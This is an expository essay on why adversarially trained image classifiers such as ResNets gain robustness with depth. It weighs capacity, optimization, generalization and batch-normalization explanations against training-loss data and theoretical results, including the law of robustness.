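| Capacity: no choice of weights comes close to the function | High, however good the training | Lowers training loss and raises robust accuracy |
| Optimization: good weights exist, but training misses them | High, but better training lowers it at the same size | Helps if deeper networks are easier to train, and helps less once training improves |
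| Generalization: the network fits the training images but not new ones | Low | Adds little on new images, or does harm |
| Normalization: batch normalization (BN) distorts the features | Can be low with batch statistics while test accuracy is poor | Shrinks or disappears without BN |

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, separates three hypotheses: robust classifiers may need more data, take more computation to find, or have to be more complex. More than one of these can be true. Nakkiran points out that gradient descent could be too weak to find a robust network and also tend to produce networks that are too simple.

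Batch normalization (BN) is the easiest to rule out as the main cause. ConvNeXt has no BN layers, and doubling its blocks still raised robust accuracy by 5.8 points. However, BN may have affected the size of Xie and Yuille's gain.

### Training loss

Xie and Yuille don't report training loss at any depth. The closest available figures are for a ResNet-50 that Xie, Tan and colleagues trained with a one-step attack at ε = 4. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability of the correct label), so e^(−loss) gives a typical probability for the correct label. Assigning equal probability to all 1,000 classes would give 0.1% and a loss of 6.9.

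| Training of ResNet-50 | Training loss | Typical probability | Clean accuracy | PGD-200, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.22 | 30% | 76.8% | not given |
| Standard, smooth slopes in the weight update | 1.18 | 31% | 77.0% | not given |
| Adversarial | 2.71 | 6.7% | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Adversarial, smooth slopes in the weight update | 2.59 | 7.5% | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Adversarial, 200 epochs instead of 100 | 2.62 | 7.3% | 71.4% | 31.2% |

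On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network is far from fitting its training images, so poor generalization can't be the whole problem. On CIFAR-10, however, Li and colleagues note that adversarial training can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images while robust test error stays large. The main obstacle may therefore depend on the dataset.

A high training loss does not prove that the network is too small, though, because for any network the loss at the worst point in the box is at least as high as the loss at the image. Some of the gap between 2.71 and 1.22 might therefore remain for a network of any size, and nobody knows how much.

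Better gradients lower the loss by 0.12 without changing the network's size, so optimization is part of the problem. But this closes only 8% of the gap to standard training. The rest could be due to limited capacity, other optimization failures, or the unavoidable loss from classifying the worst point.

Doubling the training time lowers the loss by almost as much, but robust accuracy falls by 1.8 points. The two networks with training losses of 2.59 and 2.62 have the same architecture, yet their robust accuracies differ by 4.6 points. Fitting the adversarial training images better therefore does not reliably make a network more robust, which is a problem for the underfitting argument.

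One possible reason is overfitting to the training images, which Rice and colleagues observed in adversarial training on several datasets. But clean accuracy on new images rose by 2.6 points with longer training, which simple memorization would not explain. The network may instead have become better at resisting the one-step attack but not longer ones. Attacking the training images with PGD-200 would help distinguish these explanations, because robust accuracy on those images would be high under the first but not the second.

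The same measurement would be useful for the depth series. If ResNet-638 had a much lower loss than ResNet-152 on training images under a long attack, the deeper network would be fitting the task better. Better training of ResNet-152 might then bring it to the same loss, which would suggest that the difference came from optimization rather than capacity. If the training losses were about equal to begin with, the gain from depth would have to come from better generalization.

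### Retrained BN layers

Xie and Yuille retrained only the BN layers of an adversarially trained ResNet-152 on clean images. Adversarial training had lowered the network's clean accuracy by 16.6 points, and the retraining recovered 10.7 of them, so most of the loss was not due to missing information in the convolutional filters. The BN scales and shifts make up about 150,000 of the network's 60 million parameters, or 0.25%, counted from the standard layout. An adversarially trained ResNet-152 evidently has room for filters that work fairly well for both clean and adversarial images, although Xie and Yuille do not report how robust the network remained after retraining.

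In the reverse transfer, retraining 0.25% of an ordinarily trained network's parameters left it with no robustness. This shows that robustness needs different filters, but not that it needs more of them. Ordinary training may produce filters that respond to fragile patterns, which a small perturbation can erase, and retraining so few parameters cannot replace those filters, however large the network is. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the robust function differs from the ordinary one, but provides little evidence about whether 152 layers are enough to represent it.

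### Tasks that need a more complex robust classifier

Nakkiran, whom Xie and Yuille cite, constructs tasks where every simple classifier is fragile. In one of them, the label is +1 or −1, and each input independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and is otherwise its opposite. With 100,000 inputs, the inputs sum to 2,000 times the label on average, with a standard deviation of about 316, so a linear classifier that checks the sign of the sum is almost always right.

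An attacker who may change every input by 0.5 can move the sum by 50,000, more than enough to reverse its sign. Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier does well against such an attack. But rounding each input to +1 or −1, whichever is nearer, before adding them removes the perturbation. The robust classifier is only slightly more complex, with one extra step.

In this task, linear classifiers that use more inputs are more accurate on clean data but easier to attack. Nakkiran suggests that overly simple classifiers might also cause the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy seen in practice. If so, larger networks should improve both, as Xie and Yuille's did. Their result fits the capacity explanation, but smooth slopes in the weight update also improved both without adding capacity.

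A second construction makes the difference in complexity exponential. The input contains a string of bits z and one extra number that reveals the label g(z), where g is a function that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can read the label from the extra number, but a small perturbation erases that number, so a robust classifier has to compute g.

This is a good model of a fragile pattern, and it fits the failure of ordinary filters in the BN experiment. But the exponential difference comes from the choice of g. Nakkiran says such a distribution is unlikely to appear in nature, and claims only that robust classification can require more complexity, not that it does for photographs. The proof is also about running time, not the number of layers. Depth would be necessary if g were a function that shallow networks cannot compute, but there is no particular reason to think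 that recognizing a perturbed image of a beagle requires such a function.

### Fitting the training set and classifying new images

The other theoretical paper that Xie and Yuille cite, *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019), measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a class of functions can give every possible combination of labels. A network with about n parameters can fit any labels on n points. Fitting them robustly, with the same label throughout a ball around each point, requires a VC dimension of at least order n × d, where d is the number of input values. This assumes the points are far enough apart that the balls don't overlap.

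For ImageNet, n is 1.28 million and d is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 at the usual image size, so their product is about 190 billion. This number is not a requirement for an ImageNet classifier, because the theorem applies to a class of networks that can robustly fit every labeling of every well-separated set of points. A real classifier has to fit only one labeling, in which similar images tend to share a label.

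Li and colleagues analyze robustness on the training images separately from robustness on new ones. For two separated classes, they show that a ReLU network with roughly n × d parameters can classify all n training images robustly, where d is the number of input values per image, and that any such network needs at least about √(n × d) parameters. For ImageNet, ignoring constants, these bounds are 190 billion and 440,000. ResNet-152 has 60 million parameters, which is between the two bounds, so the theorem does not determine whether it could fit its training set robustly.

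Robustness on new images can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. Suppose that points form a regular grid on a plane, and that each point then moves a tiny distance above or below the plane, at random. Each point's label is the side it moved to, so a linear classifier makes no mistakes. But a perturbation slightly larger than that distance can push every point back onto the plane, where only its position on the grid identifies its label. A robust classifier must therefore store the label for every position. With 10 positions per axis, a task with 20 input values has 10¹⁹ positions.

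Real images probably have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels. Li and colleagues find that if images lie on a surface with k dimensions, the necessary network size is exponential in k instead of d. They conjecture that limited expressive power, not poor algorithms, causes the low robust test accuracy of current networks.

Under this conjecture, a network that appears to generalize badly may instead lack capacity. It may be large enough to fit the training images but too small to represent the robust function on all images. The theorem explains the results on CIFAR-10 better than those on ImageNet, where ResNet-50 does not even fit the training images. It is also a worst-case result, and the worst case is so bad because the labels on the grid are random.

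Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* that, for certain distributions, the number of training examples needed to generalize exceeds the size of the network needed to represent the distribution. It is unknown whether photographs have such a distribution. If they do, a robust classification task that needs a much larger network would also need much more data, and adding layers while keeping ImageNet fixed would eventually stop helping.

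### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, relate a network's size to its Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. A small L means that small perturbations cannot change the output much. For a network with p parameters that fits n noisy training examples closely, they prove that, up to logarithmic factors and constants,

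$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The proof is a counting argument. In many dimensions, a function that changes slowly takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The probability that one such function matches n random labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For at least one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

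The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that makes slowly changing functions nearly constant. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have it.
- The labels contain some noise.
- The squared error on the training set is below the noise level, so the function has fitted part of the noise.
- The parameters are not astronomically large.

For a network with 60 million parameters on ImageNet, the bound is √(1.9 × 10¹¹ / (6 × 10⁷)), or about 57. Quadrupling the parameters halves it to about 28. Lowering it to 1 would take about 190 billion parameters.

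These figures are only illustrative, because they change completely under other reasonable assumptions:

| Assumption | 60 million parameters | 240 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| d = 150,528, constants ignored | 57 | 28 |
| d = 40, an estimate of ImageNet's effective dimension | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 outputs instead of one | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Proven constant included | below 0.11 | below 0.06 |
| No isoperimetry | 0.15 | 0.07 |

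A bound of about 1 or less is no real constraint, since Bubeck and Sellke count a constant Lipschitz value as robust. They cite the estimate of 40 dimensions but doubt that it is accurate for this purpose, and guess that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the pixel count. They combine this guess with a larger version of ImageNet to suggest that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters.

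The rows for 1,000 outputs and the proven constant use results from *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026). With K outputs, the general bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant is weaker by a factor of √K, unless the noise is independent of the input. The version for one output has an explicit factor of 1/512, which Peter did not try to optimize, so the true bound may be much higher, but nobody has proved this.

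*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the assumption about the inputs. According to Peter, the bound for bounded data is then of order √(n/p), without the factor d. The paper also gives a second bound, n^(1/d), which does not depend on the number of parameters and is barely above 1 for ImageNet.

The law also may not apply to these networks. It concerns functions that fit their training data below the noise level, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a loss of 2.71 probably does not fit its data that closely. The law does not bound robust accuracy on new images, which Xie and Yuille measured. It uses the total length of a perturbation, whereas their attack limits the change to each pixel value separately, though Bubeck and Sellke believe that a similar law holds for that kind of limit.

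In practice, the bound tracks robustness only loosely. The robust ViT-g from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* has about a billion parameters and trained on about a billion images, so the formula gives roughly √150,528, or 390. This is much worse than the 57 for ResNet-152, because the bound rises with the number of training images, n. Yet more data may be part of the reason ViT-g is so robust.

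The best empirical support for the law is a rough comparison on MNIST, which Bubeck and Sellke call highly speculative. If the effective dimension is 15 to 150, the law predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The prediction is closer to these results than the 60,000 parameters given by the classical rule of one per training example, but the effective dimension is so uncertain that the prediction could vary widely.

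Even if the law holds for ImageNet, having enough parameters would not guarantee robustness. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues in which one type of model stayed fragile at every size, while another became robust once p reached about nd.

### Depth in the theorems

Most of these theorems concern total network size. Nakkiran compares simple and complex classifiers in general, Li and colleagues count parameters, and Peter's extensions also depend on the parameter count p, not on the number of layers. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) covers networks of a single fixed depth. A wider ResNet-152 would satisfy any of these requirements just as well as a deeper ResNet with the same number of parameters.

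Gao and colleagues conclude from their VC bound that greater width is "in some sense necessary". But the VC dimension of a ReLU network grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of layers. At a fixed parameter count, a deeper network therefore has a higher VC dimension, and quadrupling both parameters and layers increases it about sixteenfold. Depth thus matters more under the bound than their conclusion suggests, though a high VC dimension is only a necessary condition.

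The convergence theorem from Gao and colleagues seems to favor shallower networks. It guarantees that adversarial training gets close to the lowest robust training loss available near the initial weights if the network is wide enough. The sufficient width grows with the 16th power of depth, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 65,536. Gao and colleagues treat this as a limitation of their analysis, in which added depth "can only hurt the bound". They cite Xie and Yuille for evidence that depth helps. Xie and Yuille in turn cite them for theoretical support, but the theorem doesn't provide that support for depth specifically.

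*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) also concludes that sufficiently wide networks reach a small robust training loss, and its analysis of ReLU networks omits a projection step that Gao and colleagues needed for deep networks. Both results are relevant to the optimization explanation because they show that training need not get stuck if the network is wide enough. But they assume networks far wider than real ones, and neither explains what layers beyond the 152nd would add.

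Bubeck and Sellke do include depth. For a network with D layers, their general bound becomes

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{Dp}}$$

With constants ignored, the lower bound for ImageNet falls from 57 to 4.6 for 152 layers, and to 1.1 for 638 layers and four times as many parameters. The theorem therefore guarantees less for deeper networks, but this does not show that they are more robust or that depth is better than width. Depth affects the bound because a small change in the weights can grow as it passes through many layers, so the counting argument has to allow for more distinguishable functions. When Bubeck and Sellke assume that the product of the layers' norms stays moderate, depth has almost no effect on the bound.

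Depth also affects whether the law holds, though in a more artificial way. A three-layer network can violate the law if there is no limit on the size of its weights, whereas Peter reports a 2026 proof that the law holds for two-layer networks up to a logarithmic factor. The violation requires enormous weights, so it is unlikely to be relevant to a trained ResNet.

A network might need depth to represent a crooked boundary because its layers can fold their input. A fold places two regions on top of each other, so every later layer acts on both at once. Ten folds of a line turn one bend into about a thousand, while a network with one hidden layer needs about a thousand units to make that many. Telgarsky proved a result of this kind in 2016. But Li and colleagues note that such techniques work only for one-dimensional functions, so these techniques do not show that an image classifier needs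 the extra layers.

*Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies average robustness in "lazy" training, where the weights stay close to their initial values, and finds that the effect of depth depends on how the weights are initialized. Depth helps with LeCun initialization but hurts with He initialization, which uses larger random weights. A possible reason is that LeCun initialization makes the signal in a ReLU network shrink from layer to layer, so the output of a deep network responds less to any change in the input. Width helps in networks with many parameters relative to the data and hurts in those with few.

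This theory predicts that depth reduces robustness under He initialization, which ResNets usually start from, but Xie and Yuille's deeper networks were more robust. These results probably don't contradict the theory, because ResNets have shortcuts and BN layers that change how signals grow with depth, adversarial training can move the weights far from their initial values, and average robustness is a weaker requirement than resistance to PGD.
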